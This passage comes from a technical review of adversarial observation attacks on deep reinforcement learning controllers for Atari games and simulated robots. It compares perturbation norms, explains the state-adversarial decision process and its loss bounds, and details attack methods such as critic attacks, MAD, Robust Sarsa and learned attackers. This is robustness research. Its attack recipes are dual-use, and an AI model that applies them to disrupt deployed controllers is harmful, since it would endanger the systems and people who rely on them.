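There are at least two possible reasons why the l1 attack transfers better between networks. First, its larger norm ball may let it push the wrong action so far ahead on one network that it can lose much of its strength on another and still change the action. Second, an l1 perturbation can draw a fake ball in Pong, which should mislead any controller that has learned to follow the ball. An l-infinity perturbation depends on the signs of 28,224 gradient entries. Many of these entries are probably close to zero, so their signs can easily differ between two networks.

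A later experiment helps separate these explanations and comes closest to a fair comparison of sparse and dense perturbations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) attacked DQN-type controllers for six Atari games. The dense perturbations came from a method that searches for a small change, measured by squared l2 length, that makes the controller choose a different action. The sparse ones came from the same method with an added l1-norm penalty. Korkmaz then scaled both to the same l2 length, small enough that Gaussian noise of that length did little harm.

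Damage is 0 when the controller gets its normal score and 1 when it does as badly as a controller that takes the worst possible action at every step. Gaussian noise caused damage of between 0.03 and 0.08. Each table cell gives the damage from the sparse perturbation first and the dense one second, averaged over ten episodes.

| Game | Computed afresh for each observation | Computed once, reused in another episode | Computed on another game |
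|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.02 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.92 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.61 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.30 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.04 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 / 0.33 | 0.52 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.02 |
| Pong | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.97 |

When the attacker computed a new perturbation for every observation, neither kind was clearly more damaging. Each did more damage in three games, and the difference was tiny in Pong and large only in TimePilot. When the attacker reused one perturbation throughout another episode, the sparse kind did more damage in five games and tied in Pong. It also did more damage in four of the six games when the perturbation came from a different game.

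Both perturbations had the same l2 length, so a larger l2 budget can't explain this result. The sparse ones were probably smaller in l1 norm. The experiment supports the idea that sparse perturbations carry over better because of their shape. But it compares two shapes at one l2 length, not the best attacks in three different norm balls. Korkmaz also tested a different kind of transfer, moving perturbations between moments of play and between games, whereas Huang and colleagues moved them between networks playing the same game.

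Oddly, reusing a single perturbation in JamesBond did far more damage than using a new one for each observation. Korkmaz found that the reused perturbation kept pushing the controller towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. The new perturbations caused many different wrong actions, which did less harm.

Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found, for l-infinity attacks only, that transferred perturbations are weaker. In a driving simulator, with budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, perturbations from a separately trained controller did less damage than two other black-box attacks. One of these first trained a network to imitate the target, and the other queried the target to estimate the gradient. Estimating the gradient takes 14,112 queries for an image of 84 by 84 pixels if the attacker tests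 every pixel in both directions. Xiao and colleagues reduced this to between about 1,200 and 6,000 by starting from random pixels and searching around those with large gradients. This search would suit an l1 attacker even better, since that attacker needs only the largest gradient entries, but they didn't test an l1 attack.

### Changing only a few inputs

Some attackers need far fewer than 28 pixels. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) limited the number of pixels the attacker could change but let each one take any brightness. It tested controllers trained with four algorithms on six Atari games. The attacker saw only the controller's action probabilities and searched with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of ten candidate perturbations, recombines and mutates them, and repeats for up to 400 queries per observation. The attacker acted only when the controller was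 more certain of its action than average.

In Breakout, changing one pixel out of 7,056 cut the score of all four controllers by more than half. Changing two pixels reduced the Qbert DQN's score from about 10,000 points to zero. In most of the games, four pixels or fewer were enough to defeat the controllers almost completely. Changing one pixel in only about six of an episode's 535 frames reduced the Breakout DQN's score from 224 to 13.7.

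Whether these attacks are small depends on the norm. Changing one pixel in one frame from black to white gives a perturbation of size 1 in all three norms. That is a small fraction of the l1 budget of 28 that Huang and colleagues allowed at $\epsilon = 0.001$, but about six times their l2 budget and a thousand times their l-infinity budget. Even if the attacker changes four pixels in all four stacked frames, the l1 norm is at most 16. These results show that an attack with a much smaller l1 budget can do severe damage if the attacker searches well. Qu and colleagues ran no dense attack on the same controllers, so the results can't show that sparse attacks do more damage than dense ones.

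A sparse attack can do less damage than other attacks when the controller has only a few sensors. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) built a library for testing attacks and defences, and ran three attacks on controllers for two tasks. The LunarLander controller lands a simulated spacecraft using eight readings, and the Highway controller drives among other cars using 25. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which ranks the inputs by their influence on the output and changes only the top two at each iteration.

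Each attack was run at budgets from 0 to 0.05, with 120 episodes per budget. Its score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area for the unattacked controller. A score of 1 means no damage, and lower scores mean more damage. For an undefended DQN playing LunarLander, FGSM scored 0.793, PGD 0.848 and JSMA 0.920.

The design here puts the sparse attack at a disadvantage. FGSM can move all eight readings by $\epsilon$, for an l1 norm of $8\epsilon$. If JSMA moves two by the same amount, its l1 norm is $2\epsilon$. In a linear approximation, changing two inputs can never have more effect than changing all eight under the same per-input limit. The Atari comparison instead favored the l1 attack, because its limit on total change let it move its chosen pixels a thousand times as far.

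PGD did less damage than FGSM, probably because of its step size. Mohan and colleagues used ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, so from an unperturbed start PGD changes a given input by the full $\epsilon$ only if the sign of that input's gradient entry stays the same at every step, whereas FGSM always uses the full budget. The loss at one time step also only roughly predicts the damage over an episode.

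The benchmark tests two norms, but never both on the same controller. It uses l-infinity for controllers with discrete actions and l2 for those with continuous actions. The continuous controllers are also trained with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), so the results can't separate the effect of the norm from that of the algorithm or the kind of action. On LunarLander, SAC scored 0.967 under FGSM, 0.802 under JSMA and 0.590 under PGD. The paper calls JSMA the weakest attack on this task, but FGSM was the weakest against SAC.

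We can learn little about norms from the benchmark's other results. The PPO controller for LunarLander was so poor to begin with that attacks appeared to improve it. On Highway, no attack made much difference to an undefended controller. PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, which suggests that its actions hardly depended on the observations.

By contrast, targeting seemed to help in an attack on a legged robot. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a mask to direct the perturbation at vulnerable states, such as critical positions of the legs. At the same budgets, this attack lowered the robot's reward and speed more than two attacks derived from FGSM and PGD did, and it made the robot fall more often. The methods also compute their perturbations differently, so targeting may not account for the whole gain. But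 the choice of input clearly matters on robots. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) found that adding 0.2 to a hopping robot's height reading cut its return from 3,548 to 2,169, while adding 0.2 to its torso angle did no harm.

### Results from a single norm

Most studies of attacks on controllers use only one norm, but the damage can vary even then. In an early example, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues used an l2 limit on the two small tasks of balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. They scaled every reading to between 0 and 1 and expressed the limit as a fraction of that range.

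Their attack aims to make the worst action, meaning the one with the lowest estimated return, more likely, whereas the attack by Huang and colleagues aims to make the controller's preferred action less likely. It also tries several step lengths along the gradient and keeps the perturbation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated return. It did more damage than the earlier attack on both tasks.

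So did a much cruder method, which draws random perturbations and keeps the most harmful one. Pattanaik and colleagues drew these from a box with sides of length $\epsilon$, centred on the true observation. For the cart's four readings, the corners of that box are at an l2 distance of $\epsilon$ from the centre, so most of the samples were well inside the l2 ball of radius $\epsilon$. Random search has a reasonable chance of finding a bad direction with four inputs, but almost none with 28,224. The results show that the objective and the search method can change the ranking of attacks even when the norm stays the same, so a study that varies the norm has to hold both fixed.

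Most work from 2026 still uses one norm at a time. Fan and colleagues use l-infinity, while Schott and colleagues use l2 and compare perturbations in random directions with gradient attacks of the same length. Chen and colleagues describe a fixed l-infinity set as the common choice in earlier work. The controllers, tasks and units differ between studies, so readers can't rank the norms by comparing published scores.

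Testing a second norm can still be a useful check on the first. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses both norms to compare image classifiers trained in the ordinary way with ones trained by reinforcement learning. Under l2 PGD attacks with a radius of 7.0, the ordinary classifier was right on 5.00% of CIFAR-10 images and the one trained by reinforcement learning on 55.77%. Under l-infinity attacks with a radius of 8/255, the figures were 13.35% and 15.76%. According to the paper, reinforcement learning makes the gradient's direction unstable, which disrupts l2 attacks more because l-infinity attacks use only the signs of the gradient's components.

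On these images, an l2 ball of radius about 1.74 contains the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255. If both budgets use the same pixel scale, the l2 attacker could therefore have used every l-infinity perturbation that fooled the classifier. The best l2 attack would then leave an accuracy of at most 15.76%, so most of the apparent robustness at 55.77% came from the attack's failure to find perturbations that fool the classifier.

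## What changes when the controller acts many times in a row?

An attack on an image classifier can be judged one image at a time, because each image has a correct label and doesn't affect the next one. A controller has no list of correct actions, each action affects what it observes next, and a mistake may reduce the return many steps later or never. An attack can therefore change many actions without reducing the return, or reduce it severely by changing only a few.

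### From changed actions to lost return

The closest substitute for a label is the action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return if the controller takes action $a$ in true state $s$ and then follows its usual policy. An attacker who changes action $a$ to action $b$ once and then stops lowers the expected return by $Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$. If the attack continues, the relevant values are those of the controller under attack, as Russo and Proutiere (2019) point out in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

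A wrong action often makes no difference to the outcome. In Pong, the controller's paddle can move the wrong way for several steps while the ball is travelling towards the opponent and still be back in time, but when the ball is about to arrive, a single wrong move can lose the point. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin note in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations* that Lin and colleagues did as much damage as Huang and colleagues while perturbing only 25% of the frames. Attacking the other frames as well evidently adds little.

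Changing a controller's actions can even raise its return. In *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) perturbed the frames of a DQN playing Space Invaders so that it would copy the choices of a stronger controller. Changes of about 1.5 grey levels out of 255 per pixel brought the DQN's score close to the stronger controller's. By the standard for untargeted attacks on classifiers, where any change from the original output counts as a success, this attack would have been very successful even though it raised the score.

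Small errors can add up to a failure even when no single action looks like a mistake. If an attacker subtracts 0.04 radians from every reading of the pole's angle, a controller that keeps the reported angle at zero actually holds the pole at a lean of 0.04 radians to the right, about a fifth of the failure angle. To hold a leaning pole steady, the cart has to accelerate in the direction of the lean, in this case at about 9.8 × 0.04 ≈ 0.39 metres per second squared. From a standing start at the centre, it reaches the 2.4-metre limit in about 3.5 seconds, or 175 steps of 0.02 seconds. The episode then ends at about step 175 instead of step 500, unless the controller responds strongly enough to the cart's position to counteract the false reading.

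Feedback can also work against the attacker. A wrong push makes the pole swing faster, and a perturbation of the same size may be too small to hide the faster swing at the next step.

Even a perfect controller may be vulnerable to observation perturbations. In image classification, the perturbation ball is usually small enough that every image in it deserves the same label, so a perfect classifier would be immune. But if an attacker can shift a controller's measured angle by 0.04, a reading of zero could mean a lean of 0.03 to the left or to the right. These call for opposite pushes, so no function of that reading alone can be right in both cases.

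Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, demonstrated this without a neural network. They computed an exactly optimal controller for a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. The attacker could report any of the four neighbouring cells in place of the true one. By doing so, it kept the controller from the target and repeatedly sent it into a trap.

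The norm helps determine which states an attacker can make the controller mistake for one another. Moving the ball in a Pong frame changes a few pixels by a large amount. An attacker with a large enough l1 or l2 budget can therefore show the controller the same scene with the ball somewhere else, but an attacker limited to an l-infinity perturbation of 1/255 cannot. A better network could in principle solve the whole problem against that l-infinity attacker, and Zhang and colleagues think the network is the main weakness on Atari games. A better network isn't enough when the attacker can present another genuine game position.

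### The state-adversarial decision process

The state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, describes the whole sequence of actions in one model. It extends the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Later papers that use the SA-MDP include *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) and *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026).

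In the basic version, the controller would observe the true state $s$ if there were no attack, and neither the attacker nor the controller uses memory. The attacker picks a false state $\tilde{s}$ from the perturbation set $B(s)$, and the controller draws its action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})$. The next state $s'$ and the reward $R(s, a, s')$ still depend on the true state.

Let $V(s)$ be the return that the controller can expect from state $s$ when it faces the most harmful attacker. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

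$$V(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The bracket contains the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The two sums average this over the randomness in the environment and in the controller. The minimum selects the false state that makes this average lowest. If the attacker's rule is fixed, say as $\tilde{s} = \nu(s)$, the minimum disappears and the equation gives the controller's value under that attack.

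$V$ appears on both sides, so one can solve the equation by starting with any guess for the value of every state, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. Zhang and colleagues proved that this procedure is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most $c$ in every state, the brackets differ by at most $\gamma c$, and neither averaging nor taking a minimum can widen that gap. Each sweep over the states therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, and the guesses converge to a single solution, the worst-case value of the controller.

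At $\gamma = 0.99$, about 920 sweeps reduce an error of 100 to less than 0.01, which is easy to compute for a problem with a few thousand states. The Atari player has far too many possible screens to list, so researchers can only approximate its worst-case value.

The norm enters the equation only through the perturbation set $B(s)$. If one set contains another in every state, the minimum over the larger set is never higher, and repeating the procedure preserves this order. The ranking of the three attackers at equal or matched radii follows from the containments between norm balls, so it holds for whole episodes as well as single steps.

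### The attacker's problem is an ordinary one

When the controller is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the world. The attacker's state is the true state, and its action is the false state it presents. Its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. Presenting $\tilde{s}$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ with probability

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, \tilde{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

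Russo and Proutiere, as well as Zhang and colleagues, showed that attacking a fixed, memoryless controller is an ordinary Markov decision process. With finitely many states and actions, such a process has a deterministic, memoryless strategy that is best from every state. So there is a single attack that is worst for the controller from every state, and it presents the same false state whenever the same true state comes up. The attacker can search for it with reinforcement learning, as the designer did for the controller.

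The controller's problem is harder than the attacker's. Even if the attacker is fixed, the controller sees only $\tilde{s}$, which several true states may produce. It then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which observations give incomplete information about a hidden state. If the attacker adapts to the controller, the POMDP model no longer applies, because it assumes fixed observation probabilities and the attacker changes them.

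### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the consequences with an example that has three states, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, arranged in a circle. At each step, the controller can stay or move to the next state. It earns 1 for moving out of $S_1$ or for staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so the return is at most 100.

Without an attacker, the best controller moves in $S_1$ and stays in $S_2$ and $S_3$. It earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100 from any starting state.

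If the attacker can present any of the three states at any time, it can make every action wrong and reduce the return to 0. It presents $S_2$ when the true state is $S_1$, so the controller stays, and $S_1$ when the true state is $S_2$ or $S_3$, so the controller moves. If the worst-case calculation starts with a guess of 100 for each state, the first sweep gives 99, the second gives 98.01, and the values continue to fall toward zero.

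A controller that tosses a fair coin at every step earns 50. It would earn more without the coin if the observations were true, but the attacker can't touch it, because it acts the same way whatever it observes. The worst-case returns of several controllers are:

| Controller | From $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in $S_1$, stays in $S_2$ and $S_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stays | 0 | 100 | 100 |
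| Always moves | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stays with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stays with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |

No deterministic memoryless controller here does as well as the fair coin from all three states, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process some deterministic controller is always at least as good as any random one. Six of the eight deterministic memoryless controllers stay for some observations and move for others. They earn nothing, because the attacker can always present an observation that produces the wrong choice. Of the other two, one always stays and the other always moves, and each does worse than the coin from at least one state.

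Randomness helps because the attacker knows the controller's rule but can't predict the coin flip. Staying with probability 0.9 earns more from every state than flipping a fair coin, because staying is right in two of the three states.

The controller in the last row still isn't the best from every state, and no memoryless controller is. To be the best, a memoryless controller would have to earn 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$, as the one that always stays does. It would then have to stay with certainty whichever state the attacker presents, because any chance of moving would reduce its reward. But always staying earns 0 from $S_1$, where flipping a fair coin earns 50.

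Designers can avoid this conflict by deciding how much each starting state matters. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if there are finitely many states and actions, there is always a memoryless controller that maximises the worst-case return averaged over a given distribution of starting states. The result covers several controllers acting together, with a single controller as a special case. In the example, the best controller stays with a probability of about 0.9 if every episode starts in $S_1$, and always stays if every episode starts in $S_2$.

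The example is extreme because the attacker can present any state and so remove all information from the observation. It proves that these problems can occur, but not that they are common. With a small norm ball, most pairs of states in a real task are too far apart for the attacker to make one look like the other, so observations remain useful.

### A bound on the lost return

Even when no controller is best, one can bound how much a given controller loses. The bound uses the total variation distance, which measures how far two sets of action probabilities differ:

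$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

The total variation distance between two action distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. If a perturbation changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3.

Let $D$ be the largest distance that any allowed perturbation can cause in any state, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest absolute reward. Zhang and colleagues proved that the worst attack lowers the return, from any starting state, by at most

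$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects the number of steps at which the controller can make a mistake, and the other reflects how much return a single mistake can lose. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each factor is 100.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant in front of $D$ is 19,802. The return is at most 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if $D$ is below about 0.005, meaning that no perturbation in any state shifts more than about half a percentage point of probability from some actions to others.

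Russo and Proutiere derived a similar bound whose constant depends on the controller's own return. The constant is 20,000 for a controller that earns 100 and about 10,100 for one that earns at most 50. However, the second controller can lose at most 50, so the bound again becomes informative at about 0.005.

No proof could tighten these bounds much without further assumptions. In one example task, the controller gets a reward of 1 per step until it makes a mistake, which ends the episode. Without an attack, it never makes a mistake and its return is 100. If an attack gives it a 0.5% chance of a mistake at each step, its return falls to about 67. The loss is 33, while the bound is 99. For much smaller chances, the loss is about half the bound. The bound is loose in most tasks because it has to cover tasks like this one, where any mistake ends the episode, so it doesn't account for recovery,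 such as a paddle returning in time, as it often can.

The requirement on $D$ is also hard to meet for a network with many inputs. For a controller with two actions, $D$ is the largest change in the probability of one of them. To a first approximation, this is the budget times the dual norm of that probability's gradient. Under an l-infinity budget of 1/255 on the Atari frames, the l1 norm of the gradient would have to stay below about 1.3 in every state, an average of less than 0.00005 for each of the 28,224 inputs.

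A DQN always takes the action with the highest score, so the distance is either 0 or 1. If no perturbation can change any action, the bound correctly gives a loss of zero. If a perturbation can change the action in even one state, however rarely the controller visits it, the bound rises to 19,802.

The bound is more useful as a guide to design. It suggests that a controller should be harder to attack if its action probabilities change slowly with the observation, and Zhang and colleagues used it to justify a training penalty. Russo and Proutiere found some support for this in the task of driving an underpowered car up a hill. With an l2 budget of 0.07, their attack cut performance by 30% when the controller chose among discrete actions and by 13% when it chose a continuous force. The continuous controllers probably responded more smoothly, but they were also trained with a different algorithm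 and had a different set of actions, so smoothness may not explain the whole gap.

### Perturbing a stack of frames

The Atari controller takes the last four frames as input, so each frame stays in the input for four steps. Huang and colleagues computed a new perturbation for all four frames at every step. Hussenot and colleagues object that such an attacker must alter frames the controller has already received and stored. An attacker who intercepts frames between the screen and the controller could alter only the newest one.

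Editing the whole stack can also exceed the stated budget, depending on how the software builds the stack. If it adds each perturbation to a fresh copy of the true frames, every stack stays within $\epsilon$ of the true one, although the network receives up to four different versions of the same frame. If it stores the altered frames and alters them again, a frame can be perturbed four times before it leaves the stack, for a total change of up to $4\epsilon$ in any of the three norms.

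An attacker who changes only the newest frame avoids this problem, but the size of the budget still depends on whether a study states it per frame or per stack. If each frame's perturbation in a four-frame stack has a norm of at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation of the whole stack can reach $2\epsilon$ under l2 and $4\epsilon$ under l1. Under l-infinity it can't exceed $\epsilon$, so the two conventions are equivalent.

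This restriction also complicates the SA-MDP. Three of the four frames already carry perturbations from earlier steps, so $B(s)$, the set of observations the attacker can present, depends on those perturbations as well as on the true frames. Adding the last three altered frames to the attacker's state makes its problem an ordinary Markov decision process again, with a larger state space.

Attacks can succeed without access to the stored frames. Hussenot and colleagues attacked Rainbow, a stronger successor to the DQN, on Space Invaders by perturbing only the newest frame. A budget of 0.1 grey levels per pixel cut Rainbow's return by more than half, and a budget of 0.2 reduced it to the level of random play. Rounding to whole grey levels would erase l-infinity perturbations this small.

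In another test, they computed one perturbation from a recorded episode and added it to every frame, so the attacker computed nothing during play. Under an l2 limit equivalent to one grey level per pixel, this constant mask reduced Rainbow to random play. Constant l-infinity masks were ineffective. They had scaled the l2 limit to the input dimension, which gave the l2 attacker a larger set of masks to choose from.

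Russo and Proutiere built an attack on Pong that works within both the newest-frame restriction and the rounding. It moves either the ball or one of the paddles by one pixel in one frame. They trained the attack by reinforcement learning, and after 500 episodes it reduced a DQN's score from perfect to nearly the lowest possible.

### What memory adds

A controller that remembers earlier observations and its own actions can rule out some of the states a false observation suggests. The pole can't jump from a lean of 0.03 on one side to 0.03 on the other in a single step, so a controller that had a reliable estimate of the lean one step earlier can reject a reading that implies such a jump.

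In the three-state example, a controller that starts every episode in $S_1$ needs only a step counter to withstand the attack. It can ignore all observations, move once and then stay forever. This earns 100 whatever the attacker does, while the best memoryless controller earns about 61. But if an episode starts in $S_3$, the same rule moves the controller to $S_1$, where it stays and earns nothing.

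Zhang and colleagues left open whether a controller with memory could be best from every starting state. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) proved that in this example none is. To earn anything from $S_1$, the controller must at some point move after a run of observations that all show $S_1$. An attacker can produce the same run when the true state is $S_3$. The controller then leaves $S_3$, where it should have stayed, and earns less than 100. This argument assumes that the controller can't see its rewards, since a single reward would reveal whether its last action was right. A best controller with memory does exist once the distribution of starting states is fixed.

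Memory can also help the attacker. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed, the controller's expected return is 0.25 when neither side uses memory and 0 when both do. The drop must come from the attacker's memory. A controller can always ignore its own memory, and the worst attack on a controller that does so needs no memory either, so having memory can't lower the return that a controller can guarantee against all attackers. The controller can get 0.25 only against an attacker that doesn't use memory.

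On a shortened version of the Atari game Freeway, the attacked controller did better when both it and the attacker had memory (a value of 0.817) than when neither did (0.759). Without an attack, its value was 0.857. Kaplowitz and colleagues found that, from the game's usual start, a fixed sequence of actions was optimal, so no observation attack could affect it. They therefore started each episode at random from one of two positions whose screens were about 487 apart in l2, measured in grey levels, and gave the attacker a radius of 500. Spread evenly over the whole screen, a radius of 500 is only 2.73 levels per pixel. The two screens probably differ by much more than this at the few pixels where objects have moved, so an l-infinity attacker limited to 2.73 levels probably could not have made one look like the other.

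Experiments with trained networks are consistent with this. Russo and Proutiere compared ordinary DQNs with a version that has a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. The recurrent controllers were harder to attack on both tasks used for the comparison, balancing the pole and driving the car uphill with discrete actions. Zhang and colleagues (2021) also found that recurrent controllers could be more robust when trained against a learned attacker.

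The comparison by Russo and Proutiere may overstate the benefit. It used three ordinary controllers per task but only one recurrent controller. The attack also based each false state on the current true state alone, which is enough against a memoryless controller. The best attack on a recurrent controller would also depend on what the network has stored from earlier steps.

Exact solutions avoid this weakness but are possible only for short episodes. On Kaplowitz and colleagues' random test games, every two extra decisions multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30. Their Freeway episodes had 12 decisions, while a full pole-balancing episode has 500.

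## How are strong attacks within a fixed budget found?

In full games and simulated robots, researchers have to search for damaging perturbations, and what they find depends heavily on the objective, the quantity the search tries to raise or lower. This effect is easiest to see when the norm, budget and controller stay the same.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared attacks on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. Its controller receives 11 readings, including height, joint angles and velocities. They trained it with PPO and no defence, and let each attacker change every normalised reading by up to 0.075. Over 50 episodes, the controller earned an average reward of 3,168 without an attack. Random noise lowered this to 2,915, a critic attack to 1,799, a maximal action difference attack to 1,505, and an attack called Robust Sarsa to 779.

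Random noise has no objective and needs no access to the controller. It is a weak attack because the changes to different readings partly cancel. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with 376 readings, the average return was slightly higher with noise (5,648) than without it (5,271), though the difference is well within the variation between episodes.

### Judging an action at the true state

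Many training algorithms produce a second network, the critic, which estimates future return. A critic attack searches for the false state that leads to the action with the lowest estimated return:

$$\min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} Q\big(s, \pi(\tilde{s})\big).$$

The true state $s$ must stay in the first position because the robot will carry out the action in that state. Pattanaik and colleagues, who introduced this kind of attack, computed the gradient with the false state in both positions, but then compared the candidate perturbations by their value at the true state. Zhang and colleagues corrected the gradient and found that the attack became more successful.

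An attack that makes the observed state look as bad as possible can leave the controller acting correctly. Suppose a pole balanced on a cart leans 0.02 radians to the right, and the attacker can change the reading by up to 0.04. Subtracting 0.04 makes the pole appear to lean left, so the controller pushes the wrong way. Adding 0.04 makes the state look worse, because a lean of 0.06 is closer to failure, but the controller then correctly pushes right.

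The figure of 1,799 for Hopper comes from an attack with this flaw. PPO's critic estimates only $V(s)$, the value of a state, and takes no action as input, so Zhang and colleagues had the attack search for the false state with the lowest $V(\tilde{s})$. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the same attack hardly changed the return at a budget of 0.05 (4,589 against 4,620). These results are weak evidence of what a proper critic attack could do.

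A proper critic attack requires the parameters of both the controller and a critic that takes actions as input. The critic is not used after training, so someone who obtains a deployed controller may not get the critic with it. The attack can also fail because the critic is inaccurate or gives no useful gradient, even if the controller is vulnerable.

### Changing the action as much as possible

The maximal action difference attack (MAD) avoids the critic altogether. It searches for the false state at which the controller's action probabilities differ most from those at the true state. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. If the controller draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the objective is

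$$\max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(s) - \mu(\tilde{s})\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s) - \mu(\tilde{s})\big).$$

The gradient is zero at the true state, so Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each gradient step to move the search away from that state. The attacker needs the controller's parameters but no rewards, critic or practice environment.

However, a large change of action isn't always harmful, and MAD doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. It reduced the return on Humanoid from 5,271 to 1,140, but only from 4,620 to 4,469 on Walker2d. Someone who tested the Walker2d controller only with noise, the substitute critic attack and MAD would have concluded that it was robust at this budget, but Robust Sarsa reduced its return to 914.

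### Training a critic for the attack

Robust Sarsa returns to the critic objective but trains a new critic for it. The attacker runs the fixed controller and records each state $s$, action $a$ and reward $r$, along with the next state $s'$ and action $a'$. Sarsa, an older learning method named after this sequence, uses the records to estimate action values. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty, so that the new critic minimises

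$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i', a_i') - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2.$$

The first sum makes the estimates consistent over time, since the value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The second sum penalises estimates that change sharply when the action changes slightly. The records contain only actions that the controller took, so the network has to extrapolate to all others. Without the penalty, it may wrongly assign a very low value to a harmless action, and the attack will then steer the controller towards that action.

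The penalty made a large difference on Hopper, where an attack with an ordinary Sarsa critic left a return of 2,757 and the robust version left 779. The ordinary version had the correct objective but did less damage than the flawed attack that left 1,799, so the correct objective helps little when the critic is poor. On a balancing task, with a controller trained by a different algorithm, the ordinary version left the return at a perfect 1,000 while the robust version reduced it to 92. The penalty doesn't always help, however. On Humanoid, the ordinary version did more damage, leaving a return of 716 compared with 1,036 for the robust version.

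Robust Sarsa needs the controller's parameters as well as the recorded episodes and their rewards. It also takes some tuning; Zhang and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the most damaging one. Combining Robust Sarsa's objective with MAD's lowered the return on Hopper a little further, to 734.

### Planning beyond the next action

Even a perfect critic of this kind ignores later attacks, because it estimates what happens if the controller makes one mistake and then acts normally. Suppose a robot can go forward, stop or turn left, and these actions are worth 10, 4 and 6 if nobody interferes afterwards. An attack based on this critic makes the robot stop, because stopping has the lowest value. But if turning left takes the robot to the top of a staircase, where one more false reading would make it fall, an attacker who plans ahead will make it turn left.

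In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to plan this way. A second neural network takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which the software projects onto the allowed set. They train this network to solve the attacker's decision problem from the state-adversarial model, so its objective covers the whole episode.

The learned attacker doesn't need the controller's parameters or gradients; it only needs to run the controller many times in its environment. Earlier attacks made two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the running HalfCheetah, stop moving and earn less than a tenth of their usual reward. The learned attacker made them move backwards, which earned a large negative reward.

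The difficulty is the size of the search. The attacker's network has to output one number for every input, which means 11 numbers for Hopper but 28,224 for the Atari player. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, reduce the problem by dividing it in two. Their method, policy adversarial actor director (PA-AD), works as follows at each step:

1. A network called the director reads the true state and chooses a direction in which to change the controller's action probabilities, such as more "left" and less "right".
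2. A gradient search called the actor finds the allowed perturbation that pushes the probabilities as far as possible in that direction.
3. The controller acts on the perturbed observation, and the director receives the controller's reward with the sign reversed.

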